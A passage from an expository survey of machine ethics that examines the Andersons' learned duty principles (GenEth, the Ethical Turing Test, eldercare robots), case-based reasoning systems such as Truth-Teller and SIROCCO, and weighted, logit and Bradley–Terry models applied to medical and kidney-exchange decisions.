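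Some of the scores are odd. In case 6, where the car is about to run into a pedestrian, the two actions score +1 and −1 on imminent harm, but in case 4, where a lone driver might be hit from behind, they score +2 and −2. This does not affect the final principle, since any difference of at least +1 satisfies the harm clause, but a method that added up the scores would treat the danger to the pedestrian as half as serious as the danger to the driver.

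Anderson and Anderson prefer clauses to weights partly because, they say, their work with Armen proved that linear weights cannot capture how duties interact. The four medical cases rule out every weighted sum, because the antibiotic verdict requires the weight of autonomy to be more than 4/3 of the other two weights combined, and the chemotherapy verdict requires it to be less than those two combined. But in all six driving cases, weights of 2 on the lane and imminent harm duties and 1 on each of the others give the right answer. For driving, the preference for clauses therefore rests on the article's other argument, that people can read a clause and trace it to the cases behind it.

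### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Anderson and Anderson adapt this idea to ethics, inspired by a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. In their *Ethical Turing Test*, ethicists and the machine answer the same multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists'. Unlike in Turing's test, nobody tries to tell the machine from the humans. Anderson and Anderson do not specify how many answers must match.

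The test had 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, responding to a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a principle for each. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, and 123 of them (88%) agreed with the program. One ethicist agreed on all 28 questions, two on 25, one on 24 and one on 21.

The ethicist with the perfect score worked on the project. Anderson and Anderson say this agreement was to be expected on the training cases and call it reassuring on the others. The reassurance is weak, because the person who named the features and supplied the verdicts is also likely to agree with the program on new cases. The other four ethicists agreed with the program in 95 of 112 answers (85%).

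Of the 28 questions, 17 came from the cases on which GenEth had trained. The program always answers these as its ethicist did, because its principle must fit every training verdict. These questions do show whether other ethicists would have given the same verdicts, which MedEthEx's developers never reported checking. But they don't test generalization, meaning how well a principle learned from some cases gives right answers on others.

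Only the 11 remaining questions test that, and the article gives no separate score for them. Based on the totals in its text, the outside ethicists' agreement with the program on these new cases could have been anywhere from 61% (27 of 44 answers), if all 17 disagreements fell there, to 100%, if none did. With two actions to choose from, guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

Anderson and Anderson also point out that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the program on every question, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. The ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions and divided on 11. The evidence is weaker without the project's own ethicist, who never disagreed with the program. There were 17 individual disagreements across the 11 divided questions, never enough to form a majority, so two ethicists must have disagreed on six questions and one on each of the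 other five. The four outside ethicists therefore tied on six questions, and a majority of them sided with the program on the other 22.

The most contested dilemma was the one MedEthEx had handled. The group had chosen it years earlier partly because they believed ethicists agree more about medicine than about other fields. Anderson and Anderson respond that the decision is too sensitive for an autonomous system anyway, and that agreement was clearer in the three other domains. Even if they are right, the group's first and best-known principle has the least support from outside ethicists.

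They expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise agreement, and it probably would. But pointing to the features GenEth uses also encourages the ethicist to think about the case in GenEth's terms, and deciding which features matter is a large part of the judgment being tested. A better trial would use only new cases and outside ethicists, and ask them to score the duties as well as choose an action.

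Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, report the same test with the same figures. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, used the method in a simulated robot and a real one. Their work shows that a learned principle can control a machine, but it does not provide the independent evidence about the principle that the 2014 test lacked.

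### From medication reminders to a care robot

The work on robots had begun with a narrower problem. In 2008 the Andersons presented EthEl ("ethical eldercare"), a prototype that used a learned principle to guide its actions in caring for elderly people. *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), a post on the blog Moral Machines, calls Nao the first robotic version of that work. Nao is a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Anderson and Anderson (2010) explain in *Robot Be Good* that it could walk to a patient, bring a medicine, talk, and e-mail an overseer if the patient refused.

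The Nao robot had three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding too often or notifying the overseer too soon could violate autonomy. The overseer, typically a doctor, entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours away that harm was. The overseer also entered the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to disappear. The robot used these figures to calculate how its duty scores should change over time. For instance, if a harm of degree 2 were four hours away, a steady rise would add half a point an hour. The robot issued a reminder once its scores favored reminding over waiting, and it notified the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

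The robot's principle required it to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This is close to the MedEthEx rule but lacks its exception for fully autonomous refusals, although Anderson and Anderson assume that the patient is a competent adult. The robot would persist with the man who refused antibiotics on religious grounds and eventually alert his doctor. Some of the difference is reasonable, since e-mailing the doctor leaves the decision to a person and forces nothing on the patient. But the same group derived both rules by the same method, and the rules treat the same refusal differently.

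In a scenario published in 2015, Anderson and Anderson also imagined a full version of EthEl working all day in a home for the elderly. A resident in the middle of a conversation tells the robot that he will take his medicine later, and it accepts because only a little comfort is at stake. Later, when the delay could cause him serious pain and he ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse. The scenario required no new kind of principle, but someone had to supply duty scores for every task at every moment.

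*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the later robot, which has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medication, six possible actions and seven duties. A decision tree, a branching series of questions about the perceptions, turns each situation into a table of scores. The robot then uses the principle to rank the actions by comparing them in pairs, and performs the one ranked first.

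Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give one such table. These are the four duties on which the actions do not all score 0:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind about medication | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
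| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the duties were weighted equally, charging, reminding and looking for a task would tie at −1. Under the principle, the robot reminds the patient, so a commitment to the patient takes priority over both the robot's readiness and the good it might do elsewhere. This priority determines the choice more than the scores do. The scores are again open to question. Reminding a patient to take medicine scores −1 on doing the patient good, apparently because the robot could be offering other help in the meantime.

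The system relies on one ethicist's judgment at several points. According to Liao and colleagues, the project's ethicist developed the seven duties with GenEth and also supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned its scores. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though many are impossible, and the tree has to generalize from the examples to the combinations they don't cover. An error in that step would give the principle the wrong scores, and agreement among ethicists about the principle would not correct them.

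Sorting also requires the principle to be transitive if the order is to be reliable, an assumption the group had wanted to avoid when it chose rule learning for MedEthEx. The 2014 article says that a principle can define a transitive relation, but the search checks each clause only against pairs of actions and does nothing to ensure transitivity.

Liao and colleagues write that their current robot also could not explain its actions, because much of its knowledge remained implicit, including the links between perceptions, scores, clauses and cases. Anderson and Anderson had presented explanation as a main advantage of learned rules. In principle, a machine can cite the clause that decided its choice and the cases that produced the clause. Liao and colleagues propose to restate the robot's implicit knowledge as formal arguments that can attack one another, so that the surviving arguments explain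 why the robot chose one action and rejected the others.

### Later rules, and a method that stayed small

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) later applied the same search to the public's verdicts on 16 scenarios from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare. The duties were to spare as many people as possible in each of six categories: persons, females, males, adults, the young and those obeying the law.

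Before using real answers, Awad and colleagues tested the method on a policy they had invented, "spare legal adults and most children", so the right rule was known. The search found three clauses that fit all 16 decisions, but each sets a bound on how many males or females the car spares, and the policy does not mention sex. One reason is that the two groups in every scenario differ in number, sex and obedience to the law at once, so a bound on the number of males or females can help to separate the decisions. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a succinct description of the policy. Someone who read the clauses without knowing the policy would probably conclude that its makers cared about sex, which weakens the claim that the reasons behind learned rules are easy to see.

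They then took verdicts from about 15,500 responses by some 1,200 visitors. Until then, the group had always relied on ethicists. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson explains that discussions with Edmond Awad persuaded her to give the public a say about driverless cars. She expects such cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and thinks people may accept them more readily if they help decide how the cars behave. She still holds that applied ethicists should generally guide the learning, because they have expertise that others lack.

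Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi applied rule induction to customer service chatbots. A company's code of conduct is usually too abstract for a program to determine which replies are acceptable, so they proposed learning more detailed rules from example exchanges that people have judged. They kept the logic-based learning of earlier work but largely left out the weighing of duties. Their program classifies a single reply as ethical or not, and it has no scale of duty differences on which one duty could outweigh another.

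No source fully explains why the approach did not spread, but several obstacles are apparent, including some deliberate limits. Michael Anderson says in the 2021 interview that he and Susan Leigh Anderson kept to immediate, practical problems because many people still regarded machine ethics as science fiction. They also trained only on cases with agreed verdicts, which kept them away from the disputes where guidance would be most useful.

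The work was also slow and depended on a few people. Each new domain needed an ethicist to name features, assign degrees and judge cases, and a robot needed further examples to connect its sensors to the duties. The Ethical Turing Test drew on only 17 training cases across four domains. The software was also modest. *GenEth*, a page from Franz Inc., whose programming tools the Andersons used, describes a free program for Mac computers, developed with support from their two universities and the US National Science Foundation.

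Michael Anderson did not think newer techniques would remove the bottleneck. Deep learning needs a lot of data, he said in the interview, and ethics has very little. He concluded that people would have to "do the hard work" of deciding how they want machines to treat them. He was right that the data were scarce in 2021, but that soon changed as developers of language models began paying professionals to produce judgments of this kind.

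## Reasoning from stored cases without a general rule

MedEthEx and GenEth derive a principle from an ethicist's verdicts and use it to decide new cases. A rival design keeps the decided cases and judges each new one by comparing it with them. *Casuistry* works this way. Anderson and Anderson describe it as a branch of applied ethics that avoids principles and settles new dilemmas by drawing parallels with earlier ones whose answers people agree on. Lawyers argue from precedent in much the same way.

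Some medical ethicists revived casuistry in the 1980s. One of them, Carson Strong, published a procedure in 1988 that McLaren and Ashley (1995) describe in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*. Strong first lists the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation, then the possible actions, then the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each action, he finds a *paradigm*, a real or imagined case in which that action would be justified. Finally, he asks which paradigm the new case is closest to. The principles help to pick out what matters, but no general rule determines which of them takes priority.

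The hard part is deciding what "closest" means, because similarity is a poor guide unless something determines which differences count. In Nallur's version of the antibiotic case, the patient may not foresee the consequences of refusing. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and +2 on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The same subtraction gives −4, −4 and +3 for the religious patient's case, only one point away, and −2, −2 and +2 for the chemotherapy case, four points away in total. A program that copied the verdict of the nearest case would therefore accept the refusal. But the chemotherapy verdict was to try again, and here the refusal is no more autonomous and the patient has more to lose, so trying again must be right here too.

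### Comparing two dilemmas about the truth

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, then both at the University of Pittsburgh, built Truth-Teller to make the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires. The program takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and writes a short text on how they are alike and how they differ. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old.

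Before the program runs, someone converts the sentences describing each case into a set of people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The relationships come from a hierarchy of about 80 types. The reasons come from another hierarchy, based on the work of the philosopher Sissela Bok. Its four most general reasons are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The program then compares cases in four phases.

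1. *Alignment* matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons match only at the general level of fairness. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no match in Victor's case.
2. *Qualification* marks reasons as stronger or weaker. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because clients place a high degree of trust in their lawyers.
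3. *Marshaling* selects the points worth making. It first assigns the pair to one of five types, two of which are for cases too different to compare.
4. *Interpretation* turns the selected points into prose.

In the second phase, one reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it is ahead on at least one other quality, such as trust, duty or altruism, and behind on none. The program therefore needs no weights, but it cannot rank two equally critical reasons when one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic.

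For Victor and Terry, the resulting text gives reasons on both sides but does not conclude that either man should tell the truth. Victor's client trusts him more, while Terry has children to think of and probably only a small advantage to lose. In another pair, a murderer asks a man called Josh where his ex-wife lives, and Truth-Teller treats the case as difficult to compare with Victor's because a life is at stake.

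McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones or how many. These are the average grades:

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Program, Victor compared with five other people | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
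| Two human writers | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

The human writers were a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. One of their two texts earned the highest average on all three scales, and two of the program's texts beat the other human text on all three. McLaren and Ashley call the program "somewhat successful", which seems fair, although two human texts about different pairs of cases provide little basis for comparison. Strong, one of the five graders, was also not an outsider to the approach. The graders complained that the program's texts never covered what would follow if the facts were different. They also doubted some of its matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of benefit.

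### Finding precedents for engineers

Someone has to give Truth-Teller both cases, but McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, takes a new case and looks for the precedents itself. It draws on opinions from the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The society says it created the board in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven licensed members and has published more than 650 opinions. McLaren could therefore start from decades of decisions with reasons attached, while the Andersons had to produce their own verdicts a few at a time.

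Those reasons are central to the design. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define an ethical principle precisely enough to deduce answers from it. Suppose an engineer promises to keep a report on a building confidential, then learns that the wiring is dangerous. The engineer cannot deduce from a duty to protect the public how dangerous the wiring must be before that duty overrides the promise. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts. Over many decisions, those links show what the principle means in practice. McLaren calls this an *extensional* definition, one that lists instances instead of stating conditions.

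A SIROCCO user describes the new case in a restricted language designed for this purpose, listing the facts in chronological order. The program first finds past cases with similar kinds of facts, then compares more carefully how those facts fit together. It lists the code provisions and past cases that are likely to be relevant, and leaves the verdict to the user. For the engineer with the dangerous building, a useful result would include provisions on both confidentiality and public safety, along with opinions in which the two had conflicted.

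McLaren tested SIROCCO against a version without the experts' links between principles and facts, and against a program that searched the full text of the opinions. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than either. The experts' links therefore contain information that helps with new cases. But the test measured relevance, and a program can find the right precedents without helping anyone choose between them.

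McLaren had reasons to stop there. His 2006 article *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* repeats that principles are too abstract for formal deduction and points out that philosophers don't agree on which ethical theory is best. He also planned to base an ethics tutor on one of his programs, and a student learns more from relevant precedents than from a finished answer.

### A network trained on killing and letting die

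Truth-Teller and SIROCCO keep their cases in a form that people can read. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), the philosopher Marcello Guarini instead trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Each case described someone killing another person or allowing them to die, with a motive and consequences, and the network classified the action as acceptable or unacceptable. The Andersons' 2007 overview, *Machine Ethics*, reports that the trained network gave plausible answers to a variety of cases that were not in its training data.

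Guarini wanted to clarify a dispute about whether moral judgment needs principles. *Generalists* think it does. *Particularists* such as Jonathan Dancy disagree, because they think a consideration that counts against one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count in its favour. The network gives particularists only weak support. It sorted new cases sensibly without being given a principle, but it might have learned something equivalent to "killing counts against an action" from the verdicts alone, much as children learn grammar without being given the rules.

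Guarini concluded that principles are needed to correct mistakes. A judge that could never question the cases it learned from would need perfect teachers. People usually question a case by comparing it with a similar one and trying to state the difference. For instance, they might ask why a doctor should accept the virus patient's poorly informed refusal but challenge the cancer patient's. The natural answer, that the cancer patient has more to lose, already has the form of a general standard. Guarini's network could classify cases of killing and letting die, but it could not state such a standard or use it to revise a verdict.

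Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, extended the argument to analogy. He doubts that Dancy's view can explain how likeness varies in degree and along several dimensions. He suggests that when people try to say what makes two cases alike, they are looking for *surveyable* standards, which are short and simple enough for a person to grasp.

### Whether a rule explains better than a precedent

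The Andersons want a principle that people can inspect in advance and a machine can cite afterwards. They argue that case-based reasoning would not produce this "distillation", a statement of which features matter and how they relate. They also object that neural networks cannot give reasoned arguments for their answers. Dyoub and colleagues similarly object to opaque models in general, because neither experts nor users can check how such a model reached its decision.

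The objection is strong against Guarini's network, which returns only a label, but much weaker against stored cases, because a precedent can justify a decision without any general rule. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken use the philosopher John Horty's model of legal precedent in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*. In this model, a new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if it favours that outcome at least as strongly as the precedent does on every dimension. The Andersons' "commonsense inference" follows the same pattern, which is also why the chemotherapy verdict settles Nallur's antibiotic case.

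Horty's model therefore settles the same 16 of the 18 MedEthEx cases and leaves open the two in which the learned rule went beyond the verdicts. For this small problem, reasoning from precedents gives the same advice as the learned rule wherever the verdicts support any, and it also identifies the cases where they support none.

Leaving a case open can also do harm. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. A nurse who gets no advice from a system can still use her own judgment, but a robot that waits for a precedent may leave a patient without medicine.

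Rules have a clearer advantage when there are many cases. Anyone can read the four MedEthEx clauses and see that a fully autonomous refusal always takes priority, however much the patient stands to lose. To learn the same thing from several hundred stored opinions, a reader would have to work out how they combine. A short rule also lets people find a mistake before it affects anyone.

A rule can be easy to read and still give the wrong reason. In the driving case with the hay bale, GenEth first learned a clause about preventing a collision, although the ethicist had scored the danger to the driver as far more important. An explanation based on this clause would correctly describe how the car made its choice but leave out the main reason for the verdict. The stored case would be more informative because it includes all the scores.

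The Andersons' system leaves room for both forms of explanation. It can trace a clause back to the cases that produced it, and the Andersons say that these cases can support an action "through analogy". Kellogg's *Moral Dilemmas, Ethical Particularism, and Dewey’s Continuum of Normative Inquiry* offers a reason for combining the two. It draws on examples from law and treats particular judgments and general rules as stages of a single inquiry into a problem. On that view, precedents are most useful while experts are still working out an area, and a rule becomes worth stating once their verdicts form a stable pattern.

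### Precedents for language models

Both of McLaren's programs needed people to translate every case into a special format. Language models can work with cases in ordinary prose, which makes large collections more practical. Feng, Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed such a collection in *Case Repositories* (2023) to complement a "constitution", a written list of principles for a model to follow.

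Their process starts with questions that people might ask an AI system in a particular field. In workshops, experts identify the dimensions that affect what makes a response good. For a request for legal advice, one dimension might be how much the person stands to lose. A language model then varies the original questions along these dimensions, and members of the public judge the results. In GenEth, one ethicist both decided what mattered and gave the verdicts.

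Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding* (2023) tests a related method that gives the person or language model making a decision similar past decisions to consult. In four of the five groups and communities studied, decisions based on these precedents matched the group's own judgments significantly more often than decisions based on written rules did.

Giving precedents to a language model is convenient, but the model's explanations are harder to check. A reader can check why Truth-Teller matched Victor's case with Terry's, and can use arithmetic to check whether one MedEthEx verdict forces another. A language model given five precedents may cite one that had little influence on its answer. The Andersons' complaint about opaque networks applies here too, although the precedents are in plain English.

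Later work has also used cases to help people write rules. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which community members propose policies, then criticise and revise them by discussing and voting on concrete cases. In two university courses, students who used it reached greater consensus on course policies than students whose system did not guide them through cases. In PolicyCraft, unlike in GenEth, the people who judged the cases also wrote the rule.

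## Fitting numerical weights to verdicts

A program can also weigh duties with neither a learned rule nor a store of precedents, by giving each duty a weight. The simplest model is the weighted sum already applied to the antibiotic case. If N, B and A are the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, an action with duty differences n, b and a has the total

N × n + B × b + A × a

and is preferable to the alternative if this total is positive.

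The ratio between two weights is the exchange rate that Ross's examples seem to require. If autonomy has twice the weight of beneficence, one point of autonomy makes up for two points of beneficence. The model uses the same rate in every case, which is a strong assumption. Particularists such as Dancy would reject it, and the MedEthEx rule does not rely on it. Under that rule, a large benefit has no effect on the verdict when a refusal is fully autonomous but can decide it when the refusal is poorly informed.

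### Why no weights fit the four medical cases

Anderson and colleagues were right to reject linear weights for their four training cases. The antibiotic and chemotherapy verdicts alone rule out positive weights, and all four verdicts together also rule out negative ones. The table below multiplies the right action's duty differences in each case by a whole number and adds up the columns.

| Training case | Multiplied by | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
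|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (−4, −4, +3) | 2 | −8 | −8 | +6 |
| Virus (0, −2, +2) | 2 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Chemotherapy (+2, +2, −2) | 4 | +8 | +8 | −8 |
| Surgery (0, +4, −2) | 1 | 0 | +4 | −2 |
| **Sum** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Every column adds up to zero, so the totals for the four right actions also add up to zero, whatever the weights are. The totals can't all be positive, so at least one verdict must come out wrong or tied.

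The scale for autonomy causes the problem. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 3 points better on autonomy than trying again, and accepting a less autonomous one scores 2 points better. Yet according to the verdicts, respect for the religious patient's decision outweighs his life, while respect for the cancer patient's decision does not outweigh a few months of life. A single weight on autonomy cannot produce so large a difference from one point.

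### How one score changes the result

The definitions of the scores don't require that step to be one point. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +7 instead of +2 and every other score stayed the same, the autonomy difference would be 8 for a fully autonomous refusal and still 2 for any other. Weights of 6 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 5 on autonomy would then give the same advice as the MedEthEx rule in all 18 cases.

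When the refusal is fully autonomous, autonomy contributes 8 × 5 = 40 points in favour of accepting. The other duties can contribute at most 4 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 36 points in favour of trying again, so the doctor accepts in all nine cases. When the refusal is not fully autonomous, autonomy contributes only 2 × 5 = 10 points. The next table shows the points in favour of trying again, which must exceed 10 for the doctor to try again.

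| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | 0: accept | 6: accept | 12: try again |
| **Some harm** | 12: try again | 18: try again | 24: try again |
| **Severe harm** | 24: try again | 30: try again | 36: try again |

Only the scale's proportions matter, so the top score does not have to be +7 when the others go no higher than +2. It could stay at +2 if accepting a less autonomous refusal scored −0.25 instead of +1 and the weight of autonomy rose from 5 to 13⅓. The important proportion is how much of the value of accepting a refusal is lost when the refusal is not fully autonomous. On the original scale, a third is lost. Fitting the four training verdicts requires a loss of more than half, and fitting the full set of 18 requires a loss of more than two thirds.

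A weight can therefore be interpreted only alongside the scale used to score its duty. Autonomy has a lower weight than nonmaleficence in this example, 5 against 6, but respect for a fully autonomous refusal outweighs a preventable death. Doubling every autonomy score and halving the weight would make autonomy look even less important without changing any decision. The most that each duty can contribute is a better guide to its priority than its weight. Here that is 40 points for autonomy, 24 for nonmaleficence and 12 for beneficence.

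This is only a partial defense of linear weights. The value of +7 works because someone chose it with the verdicts in view, so part of the weighing now happens in the scores. The weighted sum also matches the rule only as long as the stakes stay within the scale. If some refusals threatened a harm worse than "severe", scored at +3 and −3, trying again could total 6 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 48 points, more than autonomy's 40. Under the MedEthEx rule, the doctor should still accept the refusal. A rule can give one duty absolute priority over another, but in a weighted sum, large enough stakes will eventually outweigh even a heavily weighted duty. Ross would probably have preferred to let large enough stakes override a duty, at least for promises.

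### Turning totals into probabilities

The simple model has no room for disagreement, because it expects every judge to choose the action with the higher total. A probabilistic version turns the total, *t*, into the chance that a judge prefers action A to action B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Statisticians call this S-shaped curve the *logistic function*, and a model that uses it this way is a *logit* model. A total of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a total of 1 gives 73% and a total of 2 gives 88%. A program fits the model by searching for the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

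The logit model can be fitted even to verdicts that no weights reproduce. On the original MedEthEx scale, the best weights for the four training cases are about −0.19 for nonmaleficence, 1.04 for beneficence and 1.33 for autonomy. They give the right action a probability of 64% in the antibiotic and virus cases and 82% in the surgery case, but only 28% in the chemotherapy case. The negative weight also implies, absurdly, that preventing harm counts slightly against an action. A search for exact weights would fail on these verdicts, but the fitting procedure still returns weights because it treats a verdict it cannot match as an unlikely choice. Someone therefore has to inspect the weights to notice the problem.

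The opposite problem arises when some weights already reproduce every verdict, as they do on the altered scale. Doubling all the weights then makes every verdict more probable, and so does doubling them again, which makes the best weights infinitely large. Disagreement among the judges gives the weights a finite size, so the method suits large numbers of judges better than a single ethicist.

An equivalent formula, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives each option a positive score, *p*:

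P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An option with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The two formulas agree if each score is *e* raised to the power of the option's weighted total, because the ratio of two such scores depends only on the difference between the totals. Developers of language models later used this formula to train reward models.

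### Choosing between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the Bradley–Terry model to learn how people choose between patients who need a kidney. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps, and often several sets would save the same number of people. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others, and the remaining patient doesn't get a kidney.

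According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the priorities in such exchanges ad hoc. They instead derived the priorities from people's judgments. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four patient characteristics that a policy on kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, was named 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the first three. The result for age is probably inflated, because the instructions gave it as an example.

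This stage determines what matters before anyone decides how much it matters, a task GenEth left to one ethicist. It also excludes characteristics, such as race, that people reject on reflection but might still respond to.

In the main survey, 289 other people from the same website chose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), past drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). These differences produce eight kinds of patient, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices.

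| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The table gives each kind of patient its own score. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a second version that gives each characteristic its own weight, which is the linear model again. In that version, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The article's table prints these scores in the wrong rows, but the correct order is clear because the scores have to multiply correctly.) As weights in a logit model, these are penalties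 of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2. Age has the largest penalty, but drinking and cancer together come to about 3.3, so the model predicts that 70% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old with both problems.

These weights also depend on their scales. The age penalty is for a gap of 40 years, and the drinking penalty is for the difference between one drink a month and five a day. A smaller age gap might count for less than that difference in drinking, so the survey does not show that age matters more than drinking in general.

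The ratio of two patients' Bradley–Terry scores shows how reliably people choose one patient over the other, not how much stronger that patient's claim is. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. If all 289 people had thought one patient's claim very slightly stronger, they would all have chosen that patient, and the ratio would have been enormous.

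Nobody in the survey had chosen between saving two patients of one kind and three of another, so the answers could not justify giving up a transplant. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of that size with the highest total score.

They tested the algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each. It matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match, but with them, the algorithm matched patients of the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

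Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The matches hardly changed. When the weights are used only to break ties, the matches depend almost entirely on the order of the weights rather than their exact values. The exact values would matter much more if the algorithm were allowed to weigh one patient in a favoured group against two in another.

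The judges were lay people who took seven minutes on average to read the instructions and make 28 choices, or about 15 seconds a choice. That is far from the considered judgments Rawls wanted. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and do not recommend using the scores in a real exchange, where they think doctors, patients, donors and others should take part. They add that medical training does not seem especially helpful for some questions, such as how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A doctor can say how likely a cancer in remission is to return, but that does not settle how much priority the patient should lose.

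The follow-up *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out another drawback of pooling the answers. With a single set of scores for everyone, the algorithm always chooses the higher-scoring of two patients. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that about a third of people would prefer the 30-year-old with a drinking history and cancer to the healthy 70-year-old, but their preference has no effect on which of the two gets the kidney.

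### METHAD's map of a medical case

The kidney survey reduced each patient to three facts. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich attempted something closer to the work of a hospital ethics committee, which advises staff and families on difficult cases. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes their program, METHAD, which recommends for or against a medical treatment. MedEthEx handled only one type of dilemma, but METHAD covers several, including consent by children, withdrawal of treatment and requests for treatment that is unlikely to work.

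METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network of nodes joined by weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others stand for Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and one holds the final recommendation. An increase in one node raises any node it has a positive connection to and lowers any node it has a negative connection to. For example, the patient's capacity to consent has a positive connection to autonomy, and a loss of quality of life has a negative connection to nonmaleficence.

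The program calculates a recommendation in repeated steps. At each step, a node multiplies the value of each node that leads to it by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. An S-shaped curve then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. The steps continue until the values settle. A final value near 0 means strong opposition to the treatment and a value near 1 means strong support.

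Each node therefore does much the same calculation as a logit model, but the results feed into further calculations, which makes the map more flexible than a single weighted sum. An S-shaped curve can turn equal steps in a score into unequal ones, so training could in principle correct a scale whose steps were too even, like the one for autonomy in MedEthEx. The map is still small, with 21 nodes and 54 connections.

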